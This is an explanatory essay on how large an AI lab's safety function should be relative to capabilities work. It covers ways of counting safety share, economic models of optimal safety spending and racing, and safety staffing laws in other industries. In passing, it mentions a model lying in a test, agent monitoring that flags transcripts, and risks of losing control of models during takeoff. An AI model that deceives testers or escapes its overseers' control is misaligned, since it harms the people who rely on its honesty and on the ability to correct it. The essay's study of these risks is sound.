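# How large the safety function at an AI lab should be relative to capabilities work

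## What the safety function is and how its size is measured

A frontier developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases on the industry, says there are only "a handful" of such companies. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their work follows roughly the same cycle for each model. Researchers test ideas in small experiments. Engineers then train a large model on an enormous body of text and other data, and train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. By the time the company sells access to the model, its researchers are already working on the next one. Capabilities work is all the research, engineering and computing meant to make models more capable.

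The same companies pay people to keep the models from doing harm. That harm could come from users, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, or from the model itself, if training left it with aims that nobody intended. A firm's safety function is the people and resources devoted mainly to finding, reducing, checking or reporting the risks of its products and operations.

People disagree about how large the safety function should be relative to capabilities work. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, likened the labs' investment in safety jobs to a rounding error, based on what Olson called a rough estimate of staffing. Anthropic has proposed that the public track how labs divide their computing power (compute), one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.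 Both concern a safety share, which is safety resources divided by some total. The same lab's share can be 3% or 16%, depending on which resources and which total one counts.

### Who does safety work

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended, understand what goes on inside them, and supervise them on tasks that people find hard to check. Evaluators test models, usually before release, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into a network or guiding a novice through making a toxin. Once a model is released, safeguards staff write the usage rules, run classifiers (smaller models that screen conversations for misuse), and deal with accounts that break the rules.

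Information security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from being copied by thieves. Risk and compliance staff set limits for the rest of the firm, track known risks, and check that the firm obeys the law and its own policies. Internal auditors test whether all these controls work, and they report to the board, not to management.

Safety work is hard to separate from other work. Anthropic has a team that studies how its model Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the findings go into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. An evaluation sounds like safety work and a product improvement doesn't, but the same people do both. Training a model to follow instructions raises the same problem on a larger scale, because an obedient model is both safer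 and easier to sell. Someone has to decide whether such work counts as safety, and a company that wants to report a larger safety function has a reason to count it.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other firms sort groups like these using the three lines model. The first line is the operating staff, who make and sell the product and manage the risks that come with it. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, challenge the first line's decisions and help it manage risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work on behalf of the board.

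The standard version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which published it as a position paper in 2020 and updated it in 2024. The IIA's *Statements of Position* records that a statement dated July 8, 2026 replaced that paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision kept the core structure.

Which line a person belongs to depends on how close they are to the decisions, not on the topic of their work. In the earlier paper, the IIA treated second-line staff as part of management and therefore "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Internal audit gets much stronger protection. The board hires and fires the head of audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the head of audit without managers present. If auditors take on a management task, they lose their independence over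 that task, and the board needs someone else to check it.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) assigns an AI lab's groups to the three lines, with companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI in mind. The first line starts with research leads and product managers, who own the risk, and responsibility rises from them to the executive in charge of research or products. The second line is the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, but it includes only lawyers who advise. Lawyers who decide whether something goes ahead count as operating staff. The third line is internal audit, and Schuett noted at the time that research labs usually had no such team.

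Schuett advised against making the technical safety team the second line, even though it has the expertise to challenge capabilities researchers, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. On this view, safety researchers are operating staff. They invent methods that go into the product, as a brake engineer does at a car maker, and someone else should check whether the methods work. Safeguards staff are also operating staff, since they run controls day to day.

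Evaluators and security staff are harder to place. The IIA describes testing, analysing and reporting as second-line tasks, which fits an evaluation team that is separate from the model's developers. If the evaluators report to the head of research and spend half their week helping to fix what they found, they are operating staff who check their own work. The IIA's earlier paper listed security among second-line concerns. But the risk-management writer Norman Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that security teams design and operate controls, which is the definition of first-line work, while also advising and challenging others. Marks complains that the 2026 wording gives no examples and fits so many functions that it's no longer clear who is in the second line. For counting purposes, it probably makes sense to split the security team, with the engineers who run the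 access controls in the first line and those who set the standard and test against it in the second.

An invented lab makes this concrete. It employs 5,000 people.

| Group | Staff | Share of all staff | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 150 | 3.0% | First |
| Evaluators | 60 | 1.2% | Second if separate from the model's developers, otherwise first |
| Safeguards | 200 | 4.0% | First |
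| Information security | 120 | 2.4% | Mostly first, partly second |
| Risk and compliance | 40 | 0.8% | Second |
| Internal audit | 10 | 0.2% | Third |
| Whole safety function | 580 | 11.6% | |

So the lab's second line is 40 people (0.8% of all staff) under a strict reading of the definition, and 220 people (4.4%) if it includes all the evaluators and security staff. This difference comes entirely from how the second line is defined.

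The model provides a useful vocabulary and is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett also looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none.

### Size is one property among several

People who ask whether a lab's safety function is big enough often also want to know whether it can change what the lab does. Size is the amount of staff, money and compute the function has. A reporting line is the chain of people who direct, pay, promote and can dismiss a member of staff. Independence means that the people whose work the safety staff check cannot direct them or pressure them through their pay or careers. Stop authority is the formal power to halt a training run, a release or an operation. Competence is the ability to see what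 is wrong.

Reporting line, independence and stop authority do not always go together. A separate reporting line is meant to make evaluators independent, but it may not. An evaluator who reports straight to the board may still go easy on the research department because a research job there is the obvious next step in their career. An independent team may have no stop authority, so it can report frankly on a model but cannot block its release. A head of research typically has the power to stop a training run but is not independent of research.

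Schuett summarises a critique by Arndorfer and Minto, who listed past failures of the three lines model in banking. In one, second-line staff were too close to the people seeking profit and adopted their appetite for risk. In another, they lacked the skill to challenge what operating staff were doing. Doubling the department wouldn't by itself have fixed either problem. Zhivitskaya, another critic in Schuett's review, noted that second-line staff may not realise they see only what operating staff choose to show them. More staff wouldn't solve this problem, because it is one of access. Internal audit has the same weaknesses. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, concedes that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether particular individuals can recognise an ineffective practice.

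Competence matters especially at an AI lab because the skills are scarce. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates audits by what they examine. A governance audit examines who may make which decisions and how concerns reach the company's leadership. Established methods cover this, and the findings stay valid for a long time. An audit of the surrounding systems (logging, access controls, incident response) can use ordinary IT auditors. An audit of the model checks whether evaluations reflect its real behaviour and whether the classifiers withstand attack. This requires AI safety specialists, who must repeat the work often because new attacks soon make old results out of date. The invented lab's ten auditors might therefore be enough to audit its governance but lack the skills to audit its model.

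These distinctions affect how to read evidence from elsewhere. A count of inspectors per plant measures size. A comparison of firms whose risk officer reports to the board with firms whose risk officer reports to the chief executive is evidence about the reporting line, but offers little evidence about how many people the risk officer should have. Accident reports are harder to interpret, because a safety department that failed to prevent a disaster may have been too small, ignored, or unable to recognise the danger, and each problem has a different remedy.

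### One lab, several ratios

Of the invented lab's 5,000 people, 1,500 are research staff, including the 150 safety researchers and the 60 evaluators. What is the lab's safety share?

- Safety researchers are 150 of 5,000 staff, or 3%.
- They are 150 of 1,500 research staff, or 10%.
- Safety researchers and evaluators together number 210, against 1,290 remaining research staff. That ratio is about 16%.
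- The whole safety function is 580 of 5,000 staff, or 11.6%.

All of these figures are correct. A critic can write that only 3% of the company works on safety research, and the company can reply that it has roughly one safety person for every six others in research. Part of the gap comes from whether the total includes the safety staff, which is easy to miss. The same 210 people are 14% of all research staff but 16% of the research staff outside safety.

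Total headcount also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If the lab hires 1,000 salespeople, the safety function drops from 11.6% to 9.7% of all staff, even though the numbers of safety employees and capabilities researchers haven't changed. The share of research staff who work on safety stays at 10%. Real labs do grow this way. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 when Fortune profiled its chief executive, and it was hiring what the magazine called "an army of salespeople" along with support engineers and marketers. When a company grows like this, a fall in safety's share of all staff is weak evidence that it is neglecting safety.

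The count of safety staff can also change through relabelling, where the lab gives existing work a new name. If the lab decides that 100 of its researchers who train models to follow instructions are doing safety research, the reported share of safety researchers rises from 10% to almost 17% of research staff. An outsider who sees only the total can't distinguish relabelling from hiring.

Embedded safety work, which product or research staff do as part of their ordinary job outside any safety department, causes the opposite error. An engineer adds a permission check before an AI agent can delete files. A researcher pauses an experiment for two days to find out why the model lied in a test. If the lab's other 1,290 research staff spend 5% of their time on such work, that comes to about 65 full-time jobs, more than the entire evaluation team, but none of it appears in the safety staff count.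 It doesn't appear in the safety budget either, because the lab counts the salaries as research and usually charges the computer runs to whatever project the researcher was working on.

If another lab were identical except that it put those 65 jobs' worth of work in a separate team, its safety share of research staff would be 18%, compared with 14% at the lab that embeds the work, even though both spend the same number of hours on safety. (People disagree about which arrangement produces better safety work.) Labs could ask staff to log their hours, but staff would have to decide which hours were for safety, and there may be no correct answer for someone debugging a model that ignores its instructions.

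### People, money and compute

Even with perfect definitions, the safety function's shares of headcount, money and compute would differ, because much of an AI lab's spending goes on compute rather than staff. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, and called the estimate somewhat speculative. Of this, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute to run the models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that the two Chinese companies it also examined, Minimax and Z.ai, likewise spent more on compute than on everything else combined.

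If the invented lab has the same mix of costs and pays its safety staff the average wage, those staff, who are 11.6% of its people, account for 11.6% of the staff budget. Staff costs are 30% of spending, so safety staff account for 3.5% of the total. If they also use 5% of research compute, that adds another 2.1%. (Anthropic estimated 6% for itself for one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.) The lab then devotes 11.6% of its people, 5% of its research compute and about 5.6% of its money to safety. The spending figure is a little low because it omits the cost of running classifiers on customers' conversations, which is counted under compute for serving customers.

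Safety's share of compute is low partly because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model does, so the share doesn't measure the whole safety effort. Anthropic gave this warning with its figures, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The warning is fair, though a company with a low share has an incentive to give it. A small share might mean that safety researchers have all the compute they can use or that they are waiting for more, and the percentage doesn't show which.

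The safety function's share of compute also depends on which total it is measured against. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments and other research. A safety budget of $250 million would have been 5% of all research and development compute spending, but half of the spending on those final training runs. The totals also grow fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year. At that rate, a safety team with a fixed compute budget would see its share fall by three quarters in a year.

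Headcount is becoming a poorer measure of work done. When a lab pays an outside firm to audit it or test its models, the cost appears in its budget but the firm's workers don't appear in its headcount. More importantly, AI systems now do much of the labour. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning roughly that the model does most of a task and a person supervises. In February 2026 the figure was below 1%. Safety work is becoming more automated too. IT之家 relays that Anthropic's monitoring software flags around 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' activity each week for closer inspection, and that the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. A staff count includes those reviewers but not the software's share of the work.

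Several kinds of evidence bear on what the share should be. Economists have modelled how much safety is worth paying for. Laws and standards set some minimums, and older hazardous industries have counted their safety staff and budgets. Researchers have compared accidents and losses at firms with more and less oversight, and investigators have examined the records of safety departments after disasters. The labs' own figures are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them.

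## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

### The marginal rule

The standard economic answer is to keep increasing the safety budget as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Beyond that point, the money would do more good elsewhere.

Getting a number out of this rule takes an assumption about how risk falls as spending rises. A simple one is that each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. Let p0 be the probability of a disaster with no safety spending, s the amount the lab spends, and k the effectiveness of the spending. The probability then becomes p0·exp(−ks). If the disaster would cost L, the total expected cost is

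s + p0·exp(−ks)·L

One more unit of spending adds 1 to this total and takes off k·p0·L·exp(−ks). These are equal when exp(ks) = k·p0·L, so the best amount to spend is

s = ln(k·p0·L) / k

When k·p0·L is 1 or less, even the first unit prevents less than a unit of loss, and the best amount is zero.

In this example, s and L are in units of annual research budgets, and a lab that does no safety work has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. L = 100 means the disaster would cost as much as 100 annual research budgets. k = 10 means spending a tenth of the annual research budget on safety removes 63% of the risk.

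| Effectiveness k | Loss L | Best safety share of research budget | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 23% | 1% |
| 50 | 10 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 10% |

With k = 50 and L = 10, safety spending is five times as effective as in the row above, but the lab should spend only about a third as much. That amount already removes nearly all the risk, so spending more would reduce it only slightly. The remaining risk is still lower, at 0.2% instead of 1%.

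The best share to spend on safety falls as safety work becomes more effective, but only once that work is already fairly effective. With L = 10, the best share is zero at k = 1, rises to a peak of 37% at about k = 2.7, and then falls. So learning that safety research works better than expected could be a reason to spend more or less on it, depending on which side of the peak the lab is on.

The size of the loss, L, affects the best share less than one might expect. Multiplying L by ten adds 23 percentage points to the best share at k = 10, and fewer than 5 points at k = 50. This helps because L is hard to estimate, but there is no good measurement of k for AI safety research either.

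### A ceiling on spending

The 37% peak also appears in the best-known model of how much to spend on computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb considered a firm whose data has a probability v of a breach that would cost L. The expected loss is vL, and investment lowers the probability. For two broad families of functions linking investment to risk, they showed that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example above, a 10% chance of losing ten research budgets is an expected loss of one research budget, so the ceiling is 37% of the research budget.

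Ordinary diminishing returns don't guarantee the bound, but it holds if each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the *remaining* risk than the dollar before it. To see why, let S be the probability of loss that remains at the optimal spending level, z. The last dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss, so it lowers that probability by 1/L, which is a fraction 1/(S·L) of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Adding them up gives ln(v/S) ≥ z/(S·L), so z is at most S·L·ln(v/S), which can't exceed vL/e for any S.

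The ceiling no longer holds if the condition fails. Suppose a building has 100 doors, a burglar will try one at random, and each lock costs the same. The first lock removes 1% of the risk and the last removes all that is left. If the first lock is worth buying, so are the other 99, even if together they cost almost the whole expected loss. Some AI safety work may be like this, since a system for containing AI agents might stop very little if even one of its ten holes is left open.

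Willemson argued in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the model needs a further condition on how the remaining risk depends on the original risk. Without one, a more vulnerable system could end up safer than a less vulnerable one after the same investment.

The 37% is a share of the expected loss, though people sometimes quote it as a share of a budget. If an AI lab has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 research budgets, the expected loss is 10 research budgets and the ceiling is 3.7, which is more than the lab is likely to consider spending.

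### What society should be willing to pay

For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, the loss is mostly lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), uses the same exponential shape for the effect of spending but adds a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. In the model, people give up consumption today until the last dollar's worth is as valuable to them as the extra chance of survival it buys.

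Jones's baseline is a 1% chance of extinction about a decade from now, and spending could eliminate half of that risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Jones reduces this value to roughly 120 years to adjust for the ten-year wait. Eliminating half of the 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 years of consumption, so people should be willing to pay up to 60% of one year's GDP for it. Because spending works imperfectly, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

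That figure counts only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population raises it to 29.5%. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3%.

As in the marginal rule, more effective spending can raise or lower the best amount to spend. Jones measures effectiveness as the fraction of removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The best share of GDP to spend is 7.2% if that fraction is 20%, 15.8% if it is 50%, and 12.5% if it is 80%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

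Jones chose these ranges, and the one for effectiveness strongly affects the result. Assuming that it takes a whole year of GDP to halve the removable risk is pessimistic about safety research. If it took 1% of one year's GDP, and everything else stayed at the baseline, Jones's formula would give a best share of about 0.9% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

It's also hard to turn a share of GDP into a share of a lab's budget. One percent of US GDP is around $290 billion a year, about thirty times Anthropic's estimated total costs for 2025. Jones argues that society as a whole probably spends too little on safety, which could be true whether a particular lab's safety share is 5% or 50%.

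### Dividing a lab's computing power

The models so far treat safety as something to buy with money. At a frontier developer, safety researchers also compete for chips with capabilities researchers and with paying customers. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled one lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. (The 5% is close to Anthropic's estimate of 6% of research compute, though Gan's total includes the compute that serves customers.)

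The model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over the period and grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

where x is the share of compute in capability research, K is the lab's total compute, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of that capability. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the research share slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. The lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months in the meantime, so the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 months to about 22.

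Danger has two sources. State risk is the monthly chance of losing control of a model of a given capability while it is in use. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the lab gains, not on how long that takes. Slower capabilities research therefore increases cumulative state risk, because the lab spends more months at each level, but doesn't by itself change step risk. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies both risks by exp(−S). The marginal rule uses the same exponential, with money in place of knowledge.

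At the starting split, half of the learning comes from the lab watching its own models, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The compute for extra safety research can come from serving customers or from capability research. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service now, but better models arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. In Gan's baseline, compute taken from capability research therefore removes 25% more risk than the same amount taken from customers. But taking it from capability research also delays the end of the takeoff period, when the compute used for that research becomes free for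 other uses.

The answer depends on how much of that compute customers could then use. If they would end up with more than 63.5% of the lab's compute, the lab loses less by taking the extra safety compute from them. Below 63.5%, it loses less by taking it from capability research. If customers could use all of the compute, they would have 95%, so the extra safety compute should come from them. If they could use none of it, they would stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute too.

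The 63.5% threshold is only approximate, because it depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan values service at the square root of its quantity. Using the power 3/4 instead lowers the threshold to 43%, and using 1/4 raises it to 240%, which makes capability research the better source of extra safety compute in every case. With the square root, capability research is the better source once it takes more than 64% of compute. Anthropic's share-sale filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so its research share could still be under 64%.

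As for how much risk extra safety compute removes, Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. At a constant rate, that buys a safety share of 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending the same budget early works better. The lab begins with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% by the middle of the capability scale, and the probability falls to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, it falls to 14%. (Both are the same proportional cut, just under half, in the risk added up over the period.)

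Gan fixes the sacrifice in advance and then finds the most safety it can achieve. This leaves open how much service is worth giving up for a lower risk, so none of these safety shares is the best one under the marginal rule. Tripling the sacrifice, still at a constant rate and all from customers, gives a safety share of about 31% and a 41% probability of catastrophe. With six times the sacrifice, the share is about 46% and the probability about 31%.

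Most of the other inputs are assumptions too. Several come from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the proposal's figures are also judgments.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff period | 18 months | AI Futures Project example |
| Probability of catastrophe at the starting split | 75% | AI Futures Project example; 25% is Gan's lower case |
| Productivity of safety research | A 12-month pause would cut 75% to 40% | AI Futures Project gives the 40%; Gan assigns it to a pause |
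| Split of compute | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Assumed; Anthropic's spending grew this fast |
| State and step risk | Half of the total each | Assumed |
| Returns to research and service | Square roots | Assumed |
| Danger after the takeoff period | None | Assumed |

The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is and on the assumption that the danger ends after the takeoff period. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 98% to 97%. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period, the probability stays above 99% with the same safety share.

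### Why a lab's best share differs from society's

The single lab in Gan's model does what a regulator tells it, but a lab left to itself would apply the marginal rule only to its own losses. With k = 10 and p0 = 10% again, and a disaster that costs the world 100 research budgets, the best safety share for society is 46%. If the lab's owners would lose only ten research budgets, the best share for them is 23%, and if they would lose only one, it is zero. Bankruptcy makes this gap likely, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however much damage it does.

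Some safety work pays for itself, which narrows the gap. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so a lab that prevents this wins business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that competition will lead firms to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, and notes that racing firms could even overinvest in safety research if its returns are high enough. It argues that firms instead neglect research on rare catastrophes, which the market doesn't reward in this way.

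Competition also pushes labs towards speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the winner's AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

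In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. A cap on labs' resources could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of taking the market from its rivals. Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the share of compute to put into research that maximised their combined value, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The size of this gap isn't independent evidence that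 labs race hard, because Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe affects every firm's payoff in the same way. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of each firm's choice of when to deploy, so a worse one doesn't lead any firm to deploy later.

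Even a pact among all the labs wouldn't reach the social optimum, because the labs' combined value leaves out effects on everyone else. Other people's deaths and losses are reasons to go slower still, while customers' gains from having better AI sooner are a reason to go faster. Jones's estimates suggest that the deaths would outweigh those gains if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but a proper comparison would need both in one model.

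The models differ on what a single cautious lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model of a three-lab race, rivals may slow down or speed up depending on how large the prize is, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

A rule that sets only the safety share also achieves less than it seems to. When Gan requires all three racing labs to put 25% of their compute into safety, they move the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if the rule also set a common limit on capability research. The real difference is probably smaller, because labs in this version of the model earn nothing from compute that serves customers, and a real lab would hesitate to cut its customers off.

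## Laws and standards that set safety staffing, spending or independence

No government has required AI labs to meet a safety share like the 25% in Gan's model. Several have set numbers for older hazards, and the legal minimum for a firm of 5,000 people can range from one or two safety staff to a hundred.

### Minimum staffing

Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is the DGUV, set how many hours company doctors and safety specialists must spend on each firm. The rule is DGUV Vorschrift 2, and its annex for firms with more than 20 employees is *Betriebsärztliche und sicherheitstechnische Regelbetreuung in Betrieben mit mehr als 20 Beschäftigten* (2026). In the version for North Rhine-Westphalia's public-sector insurer, logging is in Group I, which requires 2.5 hours per employee per year. Research and development in science and engineering is in Group II, with hospitals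 and prisons, at 1.5 hours. IT services are in Group III, with banks and libraries, at half an hour.

An AI lab could plausibly be classed as an IT firm or a research organisation. The hypothetical lab of 5,000 people would have to provide 2,500 hours a year as an IT firm or 7,500 as a research organisation. If a full-time job is 1,600 hours a year, that's 1.6 or 4.7 jobs. The doctor and the safety specialist share these hours, with at least 20% for each.

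These hours are only a base. The employer must also work out how much extra support the firm's own hazards require, and this extra part has no upper limit. DGUV Forum, the insurers' magazine, warns that dividing the base hours by headcount to get "six minutes per employee" is misleading, because most of a company doctor's time usually goes on the extra part. (Six minutes is the doctor's 20% of the half hour in Group III.) The annex does not explain how the 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 were derived. A separate German law, the Occupational Safety Act of 1973, gives both advisers direct access to the head of the plant and frees them from instructions on professional matters.

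India's workplace safety code, which came into force in November 2025, requires employers to appoint safety officers once they have a certain number of workers. Indian Kanoon's *Section 22(2) in Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code, 2020* (2020) gives the thresholds as 500 workers in an ordinary factory, 250 in construction or a factory with a hazardous process, and 100 in a mine. The central government's rules under the code took effect on 8 May 2026, according to SCC Online's *Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions (Central) Rules, 2026* (2026). Rule 18, which the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India reproduces in *Safety officer for Dock Work and Building or Other Construction Work*, sets the number of officers on a sliding scale. A construction firm needs one officer for 500 workers and four for 5,000, while a dock employer needs three for 5,000.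 The rule also sets qualifications, such as an engineering degree plus two years in a supervisory post, but gives no reason for the steps in the scale.

From June 1995, Hong Kong required a contractor with 100 or more employees on a construction site to have a full-time safety officer, according to the government bulletin *More safety officers required* (1995). The threshold had been 200. The government extended the rule to shipyards at the same time and to container handling in January 2004. *Law requires safety officers for container handlers* (2003) adds that container-handling workplaces with 20 or more employees also need a safety supervisor. One officer is 1% of a 100-person site, but neither announcement mentions requiring more officers at larger sites.

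In 2010 China's work safety regulator told chemical firms to keep full-time safety managers equal to at least 2% of their staff. A draft regulation reported by Science and Technology Daily (2015) would have required only 1%, and at least two people, at firms with more than 100 employees. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国危险化学品安全法* (2025), the hazardous chemicals safety law, requires full-time safety managers at firms that trade in or transport hazardous chemicals and at chemical plants that need a licence to use them, but its provisions on these firms set no ratio.

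| Rule | Minimum for 5,000 people | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, IT services | 1.6 full-time jobs | 0.03% |
| Germany, science and engineering research | 4.7 full-time jobs | 0.09% |
| Germany, logging | 7.8 full-time jobs | 0.16% |
| India, docks | 3 officers | 0.06% |
| India, construction | 4 officers | 0.08% |
| China, hazardous chemicals (2010) | 100 managers | 2% |
| China, hazardous chemicals (2015 draft) | 50 managers | 1% |

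China's 2010 figure is more than 60 times the German one for IT services. Part of this gap reflects the greater danger of a chemical plant, which can kill its neighbours. Another part comes from who is counted, because the German and Indian rules cover only a few specialist advisers, not the people who make the work safe as part of an operating job. The German figures also leave out the extra support. The closest match at the invented lab is the 40 people in risk and compliance, or 0.8% of staff, who would more than satisfy the German and Indian minimums but fall well short of China's.

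However, all of these rules cover workplace accidents, mostly to the firm's own employees. An AI lab could meet the German minimum with advice on desk chairs and fire drills, without examining any of its models.

### Minimum spending

China also sets how much money firms in hazardous industries must put aside for safety each year. The current rules are the 2022 *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (measures on setting aside and using safety funds). Coal mines set aside a fixed amount per tonne, from 5 yuan at an open pit to 50 yuan where gas or rock may burst out. Builders set aside 1.5% to 3.5% of a project's cost. Most other industries set aside a percentage of the previous year's revenue, and many of them apply lower rates to higher bands of revenue.

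For makers of hazardous goods, the rates are:

- 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan of revenue
- 2.25% of the part from 10 million to 100 million
- 0.55% of the part from 100 million to 1 billion
- 0.2% of anything above that

A chemical company with revenue of 10 billion yuan would owe 0.45, 2.0, 4.95 and 18 million yuan across the four bands, a total of about 25.4 million, or 0.25% of revenue. A fireworks company with the same revenue would owe about 250 million, because its lowest rate is 2.5%. A machinery maker would owe about 10 million, or 0.1%.

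More is known about the basis for these rates than for the German hours. In 2022 the drafters raised the first three rates for hazardous goods by about a tenth. They cited the 2015 Tianjin warehouse explosion, which killed 165 people, and the 2019 Xiangshui chemical plant explosion, which killed 78, and said that underspending on safety was a common indirect cause of such accidents. For fireworks and machinery, they surveyed typical firms. The rates therefore come from what firms were already spending, plus an increase after disasters, and nobody seems to have derived them from a calculation like the marginal rule.

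The fund covers equipment, inspections, training, drills and emergency supplies. Article 47 bars firms from using it to pay their own employees' wages and benefits, so the pay of the 100 safety managers at a large chemical plant would be an additional expense. The fund also excludes safety equipment built into a new plant and research into new safety technology. These exclusions would remove most of an AI lab's safety budget, since much of it is researchers' pay and the computing power for their experiments. Comparing 0.25% of a chemical firm's revenue with a lab's safety share would therefore make little sense.

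Firms don't have to spend everything they set aside, but one that spends less than 60% of the year's amount must send the authorities a written explanation that its board or shareholders have reviewed. If the unspent balance reaches three times the annual amount, the firm stops paying in. The drafters evidently expected some firms to have trouble finding enough to spend the money on.

### Rules that require independence

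Other regulators let the firm decide the size of its safety function but set rules for its authority and independence. In the United States, Appendix B to Part 50 of the nuclear regulations covers quality assurance, which includes checking that a plant's safety-related parts and work are sound. The people who do these checks must have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to a high enough level of management to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", and they can't inspect their own work.

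The appendix's stated reason for not prescribing a structure is that the number of staff, the type of work and the location vary too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does set numbers where it thinks they fit. A single operating reactor, for example, must have at least four licensed operators on each shift. The commission can set that number because running a control room is a standard job. The amount of checking needed varies more, because it depends on what the company is building and how well the work is done.

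US drug regulations give quality staff more authority than the nuclear rule, which mostly provides access and a chance to be heard. Section 211.22 requires drug makers to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished batch, so the unit can block any release. The unit must also review production records and approve any procedure that affects the drug's quality. The regulations require only an "adequate number" of qualified people. Under 2006 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, one person may do both production and quality work in very limited circumstances, though the agency recommends that someone else periodically review that person's work.

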